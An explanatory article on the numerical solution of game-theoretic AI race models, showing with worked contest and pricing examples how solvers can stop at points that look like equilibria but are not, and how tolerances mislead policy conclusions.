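# Computing Equilibria in AI Strategy Models: Numerical Pitfalls and Robustness Checks for Policy

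## How AI races are modelled and solved by computer

In AI policy, a race model is a mathematical description of competition between AI developers, usually companies or states. Each developer wants to be ahead, which requires spending more money, using more computing power or taking less care over safety. Researchers model this competition using game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. They look for an equilibrium, where no developer gains by changing course alone, and then work out how it shifts when a government taxes computing power, subsidises one laboratory or imposes a rule. RAND, an American policy research organisation, built such a model of the race to artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's) so that policymakers could compare strategies.

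Researchers can solve some of these games by hand, but for many of the more detailed ones they use a program called a solver to search for the equilibrium. A game small enough to solve by hand shows what the solver searches for.

### Two companies and one prize

Suppose two AI companies compete for a market worth 1 (a billion dollars, say). Company 1 spends x₁ and company 2 spends x₂, and the money is gone whether or not the company wins. A company's chance of winning equals its share of total spending:

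chance that company 1 wins = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)

If neither spends anything, each wins with probability one half. Economists call this kind of game a contest. *Strategically equivalent contests* (Chowdhury and Sheremeta, 2014) describes a contest as a game where players use up something costly in the hope of a prize. The contest function is the formula that turns spending into chances of winning. This particular formula makes the game a lottery contest, since spending works like buying tickets.

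The companies are the players. A player's payoff is the number that the player tries to make as large as possible, and here it is the expected prize minus the spending:

payoff of company 1 = x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − x₁

Because a company may spend any amount, and does not pick from a short list of options, this is a continuous game. Say company 2 spends 0.25. Company 1 then faces these prospects:

| Company 1 spends | Chance of winning | Payoff |
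|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.10 | 0.286 | 0.186 |
| 0.25 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 0.40 | 0.615 | 0.215 |
| 0.50 | 0.667 | 0.167 |

Spending 0.25 pays best. It is company 1's best response to 0.25, meaning the choice with the highest payoff when the other player's choice stays fixed. Calculus gives the best response to any x₂. A little more spending raises the chance of winning at the rate x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)², and it costs 1 per unit. The company should keep spending until the two are equal, which gives

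x₁ = √x₂ − x₂

for any rival spending between 0 and 1. (Against a rival who spends 1 or more, the best response is to spend nothing.) The gain from extra spending shrinks steadily as x₁ grows, so this point is the top of the payoff curve and not a dip.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one per player, in which each choice is a best response to the others. In this contest it requires x₁ + x₂ = √x₂ and, likewise for company 2, x₁ + x₂ = √x₁. The two companies therefore spend the same amount x, where 2x = √x, so x = 0.25. Each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. There is no other equilibrium. If both spent nothing, either one could win outright by spending a tiny sum. If only one spent nothing, the other would always want to reduce its spending further. Chowdhury and Sheremeta give the general result that, for a prize of any size, each player spends a quarter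 of it.

Together the companies spend half the prize. They would do far better if both spent 0.01, since each would then expect 0.49. But the best response to 0.01 is 0.09, which wins 90 per cent of the time and gives an expected payoff of 0.81, so a company that switched would gain 0.32. The exploitability of a set of choices is the largest gain that any player could make by changing only their own choice, so here it is 0.32. At a Nash equilibrium it is zero. If it is above zero but below a stated tolerance, the choices form an approximate equilibrium, which is normally the best a computer can find when working with rounded numbers.

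The equilibrium at 0.25 is "pure", because neither company randomises. In a "mixed" equilibrium, at least one player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Most of the AI race models that follow are solved only for pure equilibria.

### A race model with safety in it

In the lottery contest, the only bad outcome for a developer is losing. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) added a possible disaster that hurts everyone. They used the extended model to ask whether a government that could influence the price of compute, the computing power developers use to build AI, would make the race safer by raising or lowering that price.

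In their model each player buys compute at a price r per unit and divides it into two piles, Xp for performance and Xs for safety. All players choose at the same time and know the rules and one another's circumstances. Two production formulas turn compute into results:

p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is the performance of the player's AI system and s is its safety. The modeller supplies the values of A, B, α, β and θ.

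| Symbol | What it stands for | Effect of a larger value |
|---|---|---|
| A | productivity of safety work | more safety from the same compute |
| B | productivity of performance work | more performance from the same compute |
| α | how well safety scales | 1 per cent more safety compute gives α per cent more safety |
| β | how well performance scales | 1 per cent more performance compute gives β per cent more performance |
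| θ | the trade-off between performance and safety | 1 per cent more performance costs θ per cent of safety |
| d | a player's loss if disaster strikes | the player has more reason to be careful |
| r | price of a unit of compute | everything costs more |

Jensen and colleagues chose power laws, formulas that raise a quantity to a fixed exponent, because neural network performance tends to grow with compute in this way in experiments. They acknowledge that there is much less research on how safety scales, though some benchmarks show a similar pattern. The key parameter, θ, sets how a system's capability affects the difficulty of making it safe. If θ is positive, a more capable system is harder to make safe. It can also be zero, or negative where only safe products perform well in the market, as might be true of self-driving cars.

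The contest function is the lottery formula again, applied to performance instead of money. Player i wins with probability

qᵢ = pᵢ / (p₁ + … + pₙ)

Safety enters as odds. A player with safety s has a probability s / (1 + s) of causing no disaster, so s = 1 means an even chance and s = 9 means 90 per cent. The model then needs a rule for combining the players' risks into σ, the probability that nobody causes a disaster, and Jensen and colleagues use two. In their base case every player can cause one independently, and σ is the product of all the players' probabilities:

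σ = s₁/(1 + s₁) × … × sₙ/(1 + sₙ)

Under the alternative rule, only the winner's system can do harm, and σ is the average of those probabilities weighted by each player's chance of winning. Two players with s = 9 each would survive with probability 0.81 under the independent rule and 0.90 under the winner-only rule, if neither changed its choices in response to the rule.

Winning pays 1 if no disaster happens, losing pays 0, and a disaster costs player i the amount dᵢ whoever wins. In the base case the payoff is therefore

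uᵢ = σ × qᵢ − (1 − σ) × dᵢ − r × (Xs + Xp)

where Xs and Xp are player i's own purchases. The winner-only version has the same shape. In its first term, player i's own probability of a safe outcome takes the place of σ.

Under this payoff, a player who buys safety raises σ for everyone but pays for it alone, while a player who buys performance lowers the others' chances of winning. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, a post on Jensen's website that builds up the same model step by step, describes safety here as a public good, so one would expect players to buy too little of it.

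### Where the algebra gives out

A few special cases of this model have tidy solutions. Take two identical players who can each cause a disaster, with d = 0 and α = β = 0.5. Setting each player's marginal gain equal to the marginal cost gives two conditions at a symmetric equilibrium:

r × Xs = σ / (4 × (1 + s))

r × Xp = (σ / 4) × (1/2 − θ / (1 + s))

When θ = 0, these equations reduce to (1 + s)³ = A² / (4r), which is easy to solve. For A = 16 and r = 1, the solution is s = 3, so each player has a 75 per cent chance of not causing a disaster.

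With θ = 1, the same steps give the cubic equation s² × (s − 1) = 2 × (A/B)². For A = 18, B = 1 and r = 1, the solution is s = 9. Each player then buys 0.02025 units of compute for safety and 0.081 for performance, four times as much.

If θ changes to 0.7 and α to 0.4, s appears with several fractional exponents, and no general formula isolates it. If the two players also differ in productivity or in the price they pay, there are four such equations in four unknowns. Jensen and colleagues call a closed-form solution, one that a formula can express, intractable, and use a computer instead.

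### The solver, step by step

Their solver uses best-response iteration. It imitates players who keep revising their plans in reply to one another:

1. Start with a guess for every player's Xs and Xp.
2. For each player, find the pair Xs and Xp that gives the highest payoff, holding the others at their choices from the previous round.
3. Replace all the old choices with the new ones.
4. Repeat until the choices stop changing, within a small error threshold.

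Iterating best responses works very well in the lottery contest. If both companies start by spending 0.01, their best response is 0.09, and the next three rounds give 0.21, 0.248 and 0.250. Convergence is quick because the best-response curve is flat at 0.25, so a small error about the rival's spending near that point hardly changes the best response.

Jensen and colleagues argue that the stopping point must be an equilibrium by construction. If each player's current choice is already the best response to the others' choices, nobody can gain by changing their own choice, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. The argument is sound if the error threshold is negligible and step 2 finds each player's best choice. But step 2 is itself a numerical search over two quantities, so it may miss the best choice. And the threshold in step 4 measures how far the choices moved in the last round,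 not exploitability, which is the gain still available from a player changing their choice.

Jensen and colleagues write that the iteration "is not guaranteed to converge" but works quite well in practice. They search only for pure equilibria, though mixed equilibria, or several pure ones, may exist for some parameter values. They found this rare unless payoffs jump suddenly as choices change. They expect it, for example, at extreme values, where a player might prefer to produce nothing. They set those cases aside because players in the model cannot enter or leave the race.

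### Two claims about the price of compute

With a working solver, a researcher can change one parameter, solve again and compare the results. Economists call the resulting shift in the equilibrium a comparative static. For policy, this shift usually matters more than a single equilibrium value, such as Xs = 0.02025. A government might want to know, for example, whether a tax on chips makes disaster more or less likely.

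Jensen and colleagues' first claim is that when identical players all pay the same price for compute, raising that price increases the probability of a safe outcome if and only if θ is greater than α/β. They explain this through returns to scale. If a player doubles its compute for both safety and performance, the extra safety compute improves safety and the higher performance reduces it. The reduction is larger exactly when θ × β exceeds α. Cheap compute then lets performance outpace safety, and a higher price limits this.

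The rule is easier to see when each player's choices are measured in money spent instead of units of compute. A higher price then shrinks both players' performance in the same proportion, so it cancels out of the contest. Its only remaining effect is to multiply A, the productivity of safety work, by r^(θβ − α). A price rise is therefore equivalent to better safety technology when θ > α/β, worse safety technology when θ < α/β, and no change in safety technology when θ = α/β.

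The small cases above match this result. With α = β = 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. In the example with θ = 1, doubling the price halves the compute each player buys and leaves s at 9. In the example with θ = 0, raising the price from 1 to 8 cuts s from 3 to 1, and the probability that neither player causes a disaster falls from 0.56 to 0.25.

This argument proves that price has no effect at the dividing line. It does not quite prove the direction of the effect on either side, because players with better safety technology might use the saving to race harder instead of ending up safer. Jensen's post shows computed solutions, for one set of exponents, in which safety and performance both rise with A. For the general claim, Jensen and colleagues rely on running the solver at many chosen parameter values.

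The second claim drops the assumption that all players pay the same price for compute. If the players lose something in a disaster (d > 0), the probability of a safe outcome can be made arbitrarily close to 1 by giving one player alone a large enough discount. The discount makes that player more productive at everything, so its rivals become practically unable to compete. It can then spend on safety without worrying about the race.

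When Jensen and colleagues hold one player's price at 1 and lower the other's, safety first falls, unless θ is low, and later rises towards 1. A modest subsidy can therefore reduce safety even though a very large one increases it. The researchers add that the result depends on a prize of fixed size and is no longer strictly true if players value performance for its own sake.

As worded, the claim also seems to need the condition that θ is above zero, at least in the base case where every player can cause a disaster. The player without the discount can guarantee a payoff of at least −d by spending nothing, and no outcome is worth more than 1, so this player never spends more than 1 + d. With θ = 0, this limits the player's safety, however cheap the rival's compute becomes. For A = 10, α = 0.5, d = 1 and a price of 1, s cannot exceed 14.1, and the probability of a safe outcome cannot exceed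 about 0.93. A positive θ removes the limit, because an outclassed player gives up on performance and a weak system is easy to make safe.

The two claims warrant different levels of confidence as guides to policy. In *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, a plain-language summary of the paper, Jensen concludes from the first claim that more expensive compute probably improves safety if safety research will need a growing share of compute as systems advance. Whether it will is an empirical question, and the model takes θ as given. Jensen concedes that the second claim is little help to anyone who cannot afford an enormous subsidy. Jensen is lukewarm about price changes in general and prefers discounts that depend on conduct, such as passing a safety audit.

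### Proof, computation and simulation

Jensen and colleagues computed their results. Other researchers prove theirs or simulate them, and the method determines how far a result reaches.

A proof covers every parameter value that satisfies its assumptions, but the formulas must be simple enough to handle. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) adopts particular formulas for demand, costs and accidents "to obtain analytical results" about a supply chain in which one AI provider sells to competing firms. The model covers everyday errors such as toxic output, not catastrophe. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also work analytically and identify a critical market size above which firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value for them. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg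 and Koh (2026) prove theorems about when two firms race at full speed and when they hold back, in a game that unfolds over time.

Solving a model numerically lets the modeller use richer formulas, but each run covers only one set of parameter values. The most detailed recent example, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), derives general conditions for how hard laboratories race, then uses illustrative numbers to compute the rest. With these numbers, three competing laboratories each devote half their compute to research and take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes top human experts. Under a common rule on research shares, chosen to maximise their joint payoff, this takes 69 months. Gan used a program to check that no laboratory would do better with a different share, but notes that such checks do not prove the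 equilibrium is the only one.

To simulate behaviour over time, the modeller specifies how players act and adapt, runs the model, and records what happens, without anyone computing a best response. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people repeatedly choose between safe and unsafe development, then built an evolutionary model of the same game. In that model, four simple strategies, such as "always unsafe" or "start safe, then copy the opponent", spread through a population when they earn more. Two extra parameters set how strongly earnings influence copying and how often players switch strategies at random. The values that best fit the human data were much noisier than the standard ones, with earnings influencing copying less and players switching at random more often.

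Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, used language models as the players in races of two to five companies. They first tested whether the models understood the game, and found that a model could recite the rules well but fail to track the state of the race or calculate expected payoffs.

Such simulations describe what players with certain habits would do, while a solver searches for an equilibrium. The point where the players settle may or may not be a Nash equilibrium. The rounds of best-response iteration are only steps in a search, even though they resemble companies reacting to each other month by month. The values 0.09 and 0.21 on the way to 0.25 therefore do not predict what any company will spend next quarter.

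### Where a computed answer can mislead

A proved equilibrium can rest on bad assumptions. A computed one can do that too, and it has some troubles of its own:

- The solver can stop at a set of choices that is not an equilibrium. If its search for a best response looks only at nearby choices, for instance, it will miss a large change that pays.
- It can fail to converge, with each round of replies sending the players somewhere new.
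- The game can have several equilibria. The solver reports one of them, and the starting guess may decide which, a matter that economists call equilibrium selection.
- The answer can depend on the functional form, the kind of formula chosen for a relationship as distinct from the numbers put into it. Nobody has observed that the chance of winning an AI race equals a company's share of total performance, and another plausible contest function might reverse the effect of a compute tax.

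## Points that look like equilibria but are not

A solver stops when the players' current choices pass some test. Many common tests are weaker than the definition of a Nash equilibrium, so the solver can quickly stop at a point where some player would gain by switching, and give no error message.

### Four definitions and four tests

Let uᵢ be player i's payoff as a function of that player's own choice xᵢ, with everybody else's choices held fixed.

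- At a stationary point, the slope ∂uᵢ/∂xᵢ is zero for every player, so a tiny change in xᵢ leaves uᵢ the same to first order. Economists call this the first-order condition.
- At a local equilibrium, no small change in xᵢ raises uᵢ, for any player. Where the slope is zero, it is enough that the payoff curve bends downwards, which means that ∂²uᵢ/∂xᵢ² is negative. This second-order test tells a peak from the bottom of a dip.
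- At a Nash equilibrium, no change of any size raises uᵢ, so testing for one means comparing a player's payoff with the payoff from every other choice open to it.
- At an approximate equilibrium with tolerance ε, some change may raise uᵢ, but only by less than ε.

If payoffs are smooth and no player's choice lies at the edge of the allowed range, every Nash equilibrium is a local equilibrium and every local equilibrium is a stationary point, but neither statement always holds in reverse.

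At the edge of the range, a Nash equilibrium need not be stationary. Suppose a third company joins the lottery contest, with costs three times as high as those of the other two. If the original companies spend 0.25 each, a small amount of spending by the newcomer would raise its chance of winning at a rate of 2 per unit but cost 3 per unit, so it stays out. This is a Nash equilibrium, although the newcomer's payoff has a slope of −1 at zero spending. A program that sets all three slopes to zero instead finds a point where the newcomer spends −0.08.

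The choices in an approximate equilibrium may be neither stationary nor close to any exact equilibrium of the game.

The tests agree when each player's payoff has a single peak. A stationary point of such a payoff, if the curve bends downwards there, is the best choice overall. The lottery contest has single-peaked payoffs, and *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* (2023) notes that contests with concave payoffs, whose slope only falls, always have exactly one equilibrium. One of the classical theorems collected in *Simultaneous incremental support adjustment and metagame solving* (Martin and Sandholm, 2024) guarantees that a pure equilibrium exists when choices lie in a closed, bounded and convex range and payoffs are continuous and, roughly speaking, single-peaked in the player's own choice. Both games below have payoffs with two peaks.

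### A price game with nine candidates

Judd, Renner and Schmedders (2012), in *Finding all pure-strategy equilibria in games with continuous strategies*, built a small game to show how far apart the tests can be. Two firms each sell one product, which costs 1 per unit to make, and each sets a price. A firm has some loyal customers who want only its product and buy 50 − p units at price p. There are also n customers who want some of both products and are very sensitive to price. If the rival charges q, a firm's profit is

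(p − 1) × [50 − p + n / (p³ × √(1/p² + 1/q²))]

where the last term is what the shared customers buy.

A firm can charge a high price and profit from its loyal customers, or charge a low price and sell in volume to the shared ones. A price in between does neither well, so the profit curve has two peaks with a dip between them.

With n = 2700, Judd and colleagues used a method that finds all solutions of a system of polynomial equations to look for every pair of positive prices at which both firms' profits have zero slope. They found nine such pairs. They applied the second-order test to these, and then checked whether either firm could do better with a completely different price.

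| Prices of the two firms | Second-order test | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| 1.757 and 1.757 | passes | no |
| 8.076 and 8.076 | fails | no |
| 22.987 and 22.987 | passes | no |
| 2.036 and 5.631, and the reverse | fails | no |
| 7.698 and 24.259, and the reverse | fails | no |
| 2.168 and 25.157, and the reverse | passes | yes |

All five solutions that fail the second-order test include an intermediate price, between 5.6 and 8.1. When both firms charge 8.076, each earns about 504. Either firm would earn about 508 by moving alone to 7, or about 506 by moving alone to 9, so 8.076 is a local minimum of each firm's profit.

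The four surviving points are all local equilibria, but two of them are not true equilibria. When both firms charge 1.757, each makes 504.6, of which about 468 comes from the shared customers. Either firm would lose money by changing its price slightly. But if one firm gives up on the shared customers and charges 25.22, it makes 607.3, of which 600 comes from its loyal customers. Competition for the shared customers has pushed prices so low that giving them up is more profitable, and a test that tries only small price changes would miss this.

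The pair at 22.987 fails in the opposite direction. Each firm makes about 673 there but could make about 724 by cutting its price to roughly 2.2.

In the two true equilibria, one firm charges 2.168 and makes about 724, while the other charges 25.157 and makes about 609. If the high-price firm joined the price war, it would make at most about 551. The two equilibria are mirror images, but Judd and colleagues point out that a slight change in demand would leave two equilibria that are not symmetric to each other.

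They then varied the number of shared customers, n, and counted the pure equilibria each time:

| Shared customers, n | Pure equilibria | What the firms do |
|---|---|---|
| 500 to 2470 | 1 | both charge high prices |
| 2471 to 2480 | 0 | |
| 2481 to 3020 | 2 | one charges a high price and the other a low one |
| 3021 to 3317 | 0 | |
| 3318 to 3400 | 1 | both charge low prices |

Why two of the ranges have no equilibrium is less obvious. When n = 2475 and both firms charge about 23.2, each makes 667.2, but a firm that cuts its price to about 2.2 makes 668.3. Its rival then has few shared customers left to keep, so it raises its price to about 25.2. Against that higher price, the first firm makes 668.7 by keeping its low price and 670.0 by going back to about 23.3, so at each of these prices one of the firms gains by changing its price.

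In those ranges the game has no pure equilibrium, so any pair of prices a solver returns is wrong. But the pair near 23.2 is a stationary point, a local equilibrium, and an approximate equilibrium in which neither firm can raise its profit by more than 0.2 per cent. A researcher who saw only those three results would have no reason to suspect that no pure equilibrium exists.

### A race in which quitting pays

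The same thing happens in a contest much closer to the AI race models. Take n players, a prize of 1 and a cost of 1 per unit of effort, and let effort count more or less than proportionally:

chance that player i wins = xᵢ^r / (x₁^r + … + xₙ^r)

With r = 1, this is the lottery contest. A larger r makes the contest more decisive, so a small lead in effort brings a large lead in the chance of winning. With r = 3, a player who puts in twice the effort of a single rival wins with probability 8/9. In the race model of Jensen and colleagues, β corresponds to r when the players are equally productive.

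If all players choose the same effort x, each one's marginal gain from more effort is r(n − 1)/(n²x). Setting this equal to the marginal cost of 1 gives the symmetric stationary point:

x = (n − 1)r / n²

Each player then wins with probability 1/n and has a payoff of

1/n − (n − 1)r/n²

which is negative once r exceeds n/(n − 1). A player who spends nothing gets zero, since the others' spending leaves it with no chance of winning and no bill to pay. So above that threshold, quitting beats the stationary point, and the stationary point is not a Nash equilibrium.

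The result of the second-order test does not change at the threshold. The payoff curve bends downwards at the symmetric point as long as r(n − 2) is less than n. For two players this holds for any r, as Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1994) also show in *The solution to the Tullock rent-seeking game when R > 2*.

| Players | Quitting pays better when r is above | Still a local equilibrium when r is below |
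|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | any value |
| 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| 10 | 1.11 | 1.25 |

Adding laboratories can make the formula fail even if r stays the same. With r = 1.5 and two laboratories, the formula gives a true equilibrium in which each spends 0.375 and expects a payoff of 0.125. With five laboratories, it gives spending of 0.24 each and a payoff of −0.04. Their total spending would be 1.2 for a prize worth 1, which is a useful warning sign. One actual equilibrium of the five-player game has two laboratories spending 0.375 each and the other three staying out. A modeller who used the formula to study the entry of new laboratories would wrongly conclude that every entrant races.

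A similar calculation works when players are not identical. At any stationary point with positive effort, a player who wins with probability w spends r × w × (1 − w), so its payoff is w − r × w × (1 − w). This is at least zero only if w is at least 1 − 1/r. When r is above 2, every player who stays in the race therefore needs a winning probability above one half, which two players cannot both have. A player racing alone would always want to spend a little less. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (2024) uses this argument to prove that there is no pure equilibrium when every player's exponent exceeds 2, however many players there are and even if their exponents differ.

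### The case r = 3

Two players with r = 3 have their symmetric stationary point at 0.75 each. Each wins half the time, so the payoff is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25. If player 2 spends 0.75, player 1 has these prospects:

| Player 1 spends | Chance of winning | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.036 | −0.214 |
| 0.46 | 0.187 | −0.273 |
| 0.60 | 0.339 | −0.261 |
| 0.75 | 0.500 | −0.250 |
| 0.90 | 0.633 | −0.267 |
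| 1.00 | 0.703 | −0.297 |

The payoff falls from zero, reaches a minimum near 0.46, rises slightly to a local maximum at 0.75 and falls again. So 0.75 is a local equilibrium, but quitting gives a higher payoff than any point on that peak.

Both players quitting is not an equilibrium either, for the same reason as in the lottery contest, so the players must randomise. Ewerhart (2015), in *Mixed equilibria in Tullock contests*, shows that when r is above 2, players in any symmetric mixed equilibrium randomise over infinitely many separate spending levels that shrink towards zero. In Ewerhart's numerical solution for r = 3, each player spends 0.601 with probability 0.79, 0.144 with probability 0.14, 0.047 with probability 0.04, and smaller amounts otherwise. Players spend 0.5 on average and expect a payoff of zero, so the false equilibrium overstates spending by 50%.

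Researchers have mistaken this point for an equilibrium. Baye and colleagues recount a laboratory experiment by Millner and Pratt, published in 1989, in which people competed for a prize of 8 dollars. With r = 1, theory predicted average spending of 2 dollars, and people spent 2.24. With r = 3, the experimenters took the stationary point as their prediction, which is 6 dollars, and people spent 3.34. The data rejected that prediction overwhelmingly. It looked as though the theory had failed, but 6 dollars was never an equilibrium. Baye and colleagues found the results consistent with the mixed equilibrium, in which total spending cannot exceed the prize on average. (Ewerhart's solution would put average spending at 4 dollars, still somewhat more than people spent.)

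Some theorists rule out this problem by proof. *Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (2026) studies contests fought over several battles at once, where the return to effort can rise as a player nears the number of wins that earns a larger prize. A point that satisfies the first-order conditions therefore may not be an equilibrium. The paper limits how sharply prizes may rise with wins, and shows that under this limit each player's payoff rises up to the candidate point and falls beyond it. The limit is sufficient but not necessary for a pure equilibrium.

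### How a local search misses the exit

Best-response iteration can also stop at 0.75, even though the best reply to 0.75 is zero, because many programs search for the best reply with a local optimiser. This routine begins at a starting value, follows the slope of the payoff uphill, and stops when the slope or the step becomes negligible. With the payoffs in the table for r = 3, a routine that starts above 0.46 ends at 0.75, and one that starts below 0.46 ends at zero.

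A natural starting value for each round's search is the player's own choice from the previous round. Suppose both players start at 0.70. The local peak against 0.70 is at 0.744, and the local peak against 0.744 is at 0.750. The program then stops because the next round changes nothing to three decimals. The iteration converges as smoothly as it does in the lottery contest, but the program never computed a best response. A true best-response step would have sent both players to zero in the first round, and the iteration would not have settled.

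The way a program represents choices can also prevent a player from spending nothing. To stop an optimiser from trying negative spending, programmers often let it search over all real numbers and convert the result to a positive one. Martin and Sandholm (2024) use such conversions. One they list, softplus, turns any number into a strictly positive one, so spending can never be exactly zero. It can still get close to zero, but only if the search moves in that direction.

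Jensen and colleagues assume that players cannot leave the race. This is legitimate, but it has an effect only if players must also spend some minimum amount. In the contest with r = 3, a laboratory that cannot quit but has no minimum spending can spend 0.01 and get a payoff of −0.01 instead of −0.25.

### Evidence from fitting demand models

The best evidence on how often this kind of trouble affects published work comes from a related problem in economics, where researchers estimate how strongly buyers react to prices. They use a program to search for the demand model's parameter values that minimise a score for how badly the model fits sales data. The score can have many dips, so the search faces the same difficulty as a player looking for the top of a payoff curve with several peaks.

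Knittel and Metaxoglou (2014), in *Estimation of Random-Coefficient Demand Models*, fitted a widely used model of this kind to two well-known data sets, one on cars and one on breakfast cereals. They ran 11 optimisation algorithms from 50 starting points each, with both a loose and a tight tolerance for one of the inner calculations, for a total of 1,100 runs per data set. The algorithms' exit codes indicated convergence in 988 runs for cars and 883 for cereals.

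Many of the runs had not found a minimum. Some stopped where the slope was far from zero, or where the curvature was wrong for a minimum. Others stopped at local minima that were not the lowest. The lowest score for cars was 157.79, but 59 runs ended at a point that scored 204.56 and passed both the first-order and second-order tests.

The differences mattered for policy questions. Knittel and Metaxoglou used each set of estimates to simulate a merger between car makers. Even after they kept only the converged runs with the tight tolerance and removed outliers, the predicted rise in profits ranged from 485 million to 2,548 million dollars, and the predicted loss to consumers from 1,165 million to 4,328 million. Two minima with nearly the same score gave profit changes that differed by a factor of 2.5. Of the earlier studies they checked that used such models, six named their algorithm, three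 mentioned trying several starting values, and none reported checking the first-order or second-order conditions.

Conlon and Gortmaker (2020), in *Best Practices for Differentiated Products Demand Estimation with PyBLP*, reached a much more optimistic conclusion. PyBLP is their free software for estimating these models. They repeated the exercise with 50 random starting points and several algorithms, and reproduced the scattered answers by using very loose stopping rules. Knittel and Metaxoglou had let their algorithms stop once the parameters and the score changed by less than 0.001. Tighter stopping rules alone removed all the scatter for the cereal data. For the car data, Conlon and Gortmaker also had to use a more accurate method of averaging over consumers, which the original code had approximated with a small number of random draws. They note that this agrees with Brunner, Heiss and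 colleagues, who found that error from the random draws made the car estimates unstable. In Conlon and Gortmaker's own simulated data, more than 99 per cent of runs with algorithms that use slopes reached a proper local minimum.

Their reply is convincing for this class of models, though they caution that their simulated problems were small enough to solve thousands of times and that no algorithm can guarantee finding the lowest point of such a score. The reply applies only partly to games. Careful calculation removes the errors caused by loose tolerances and random noise, but the point at 0.75 in the contest with r = 3 is an exact local equilibrium, so a tighter tolerance will only locate it more precisely.

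Two candidate equilibria cannot be ranked by a single score, the way two estimation runs can, because each player has its own payoff. The nearest substitute is exploitability.

### Measuring the distance from equilibrium

*ApproxED* (Martin and Sandholm, 2025) defines a player's regret as the most it could gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. Exploitability here means the largest regret of any player, whereas *ApproxED* uses the word for the sum of all players' regrets. Both measures are zero at the same points, and with n players the sum is at most n times the largest regret. At the false equilibrium of the contest with r = 3, the largest regret is 0.25 and the sum is 0.5. Papers use both measures, so a tolerance of 0.01 does not mean the same thing in every paper.

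Computing exploitability requires each player's true best response, which a local search can miss. Martin and Sandholm describe an older method that replaces the best response with a short step uphill from the current choice. At a stationary point there is no uphill direction, so the step and the estimated exploitability are both zero. A solver that uses this estimate will certify the false equilibrium at 0.75.

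In these examples, the result of one test is a poor guide to the result of another. "Largest gain" is the exploitability, measured in each game's units, so the price game's figures are amounts of profit.

| Choices | Slopes all zero? | Local equilibrium? | Largest gain | Nash equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price game, both at 8.076 | yes | no | 201 | no |
| Price game, both at 1.757 | yes | yes | 103 | no |
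| Price game, 2.168 and 25.157 | yes | yes | 0 | yes |
| Contest with r = 3, both at 0.75 | yes | yes | 0.25 | no |
| Contest with r = 2.02, both at 0.505 | yes | yes | 0.005 | no |
| Lottery contest, 0.15 and 0.25 | no | no | 0.025 | no |
| Lottery contest with a high-cost newcomer, 0.25, 0.25 and 0 | no | yes | 0 | yes |

When r = 2.02, each player loses 0.005 by racing and could avoid the loss by quitting. With a tolerance of 0.01, their choices still count as an approximate equilibrium, even though the game has no pure equilibrium.

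### What a tolerance allows

In the lottery contest, suppose the solver returns spending of 0.15 for company 1 and 0.25 for company 2. Company 1 wins with probability 0.375 and has a payoff of 0.225. Its best response is to spend 0.25, which would raise its payoff to 0.25. Company 2 could gain only 0.0004 by changing its spending. The exploitability is therefore 0.025, or 2.5 per cent of the prize, even though company 1 spends 40 per cent less than in equilibrium.

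A point can meet a small tolerance and still be far from equilibrium because a payoff curve is nearly flat at its peak. Near the equilibrium of this contest, a company whose spending is wrong by e loses about 2e². A tolerance of 0.01 therefore allows an error of about 0.07 in spending, or 28 per cent of the equilibrium level, and a tolerance of 0.0001 allows about 3 per cent. Reducing the error tenfold requires a tolerance a hundred times smaller.

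The scale of the payoffs matters too. If the prize is a billion dollars, a gain of 0.025 is 25 million dollars. To avoid depending on units, some researchers measure the gain as a fraction of the best payoff available. *Best-Response Dynamics in Tullock Contests with Convex Costs* defines an approximate equilibrium this way, and *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (2022) stops its solver for contests when this fraction, the relative loss, is below 0.0001. Company 1's relative loss in the example is 10 per cent. In the lottery contest, a relative loss of 0.0001 would leave an error in spending of about 1.4 per cent. But the fraction is unreliable when payoffs are close to zero or negative, as they often are in race models with a disaster cost.

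Many solvers, including that of Jensen and colleagues, stop when the choices barely change between steps, rather than when exploitability is low. Small changes can mean that the search has reached an equilibrium, or only that it is moving slowly. Suppose the iteration is damped, so that each company moves only 1 per cent of the way to its best response, and stops when a step is shorter than 0.001. Starting from 0.05 each, the lottery contest halts at about 0.13, a little over half the equilibrium value, because each company is then 0.1 from its best response and would move only 0.001. Starting from 0.01, it halts at once.

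A tolerance can also be too strict, because ordinary computer arithmetic carries only about 16 significant digits. Conlon and Gortmaker recommend a tolerance between 10⁻¹⁴ and 10⁻¹² for the inner calculation of their demand models, and they warn that a program may never satisfy one tighter than its arithmetic allows.

### Small disaster probabilities

In policy work, spending often matters mainly because it affects something else, such as the probability of a disaster. If that probability is small, it contributes little to any player's payoff, so a tolerance on payoffs does little to limit the error in it.

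Take a laboratory in the race model of Jensen and colleagues that wins half the time, loses 1 in a disaster, pays 1 per unit of compute and faces a rival whose system is perfectly safe. A disaster costs this laboratory 1.5, made up of the harm of 1 and its half-chance of a prize of 1. Hold performance fixed and let its safety be s = 1000 × √X, where X is the compute it spends on safety. The probability of a disaster is 1/(1 + s), so the laboratory wants to minimise

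1.5 / (1 + s) + X

The minimum is at X = 0.0081, where the probability of a disaster is 1.10 per cent. The next table shows which disaster probabilities are compatible with each tolerance on the laboratory's payoff:

| Tolerance | Lowest disaster probability | Highest disaster probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.6% | 2.2% |
| 0.001 | 0.90% | 1.35% |
| 0.0001 | 1.03% | 1.17% |

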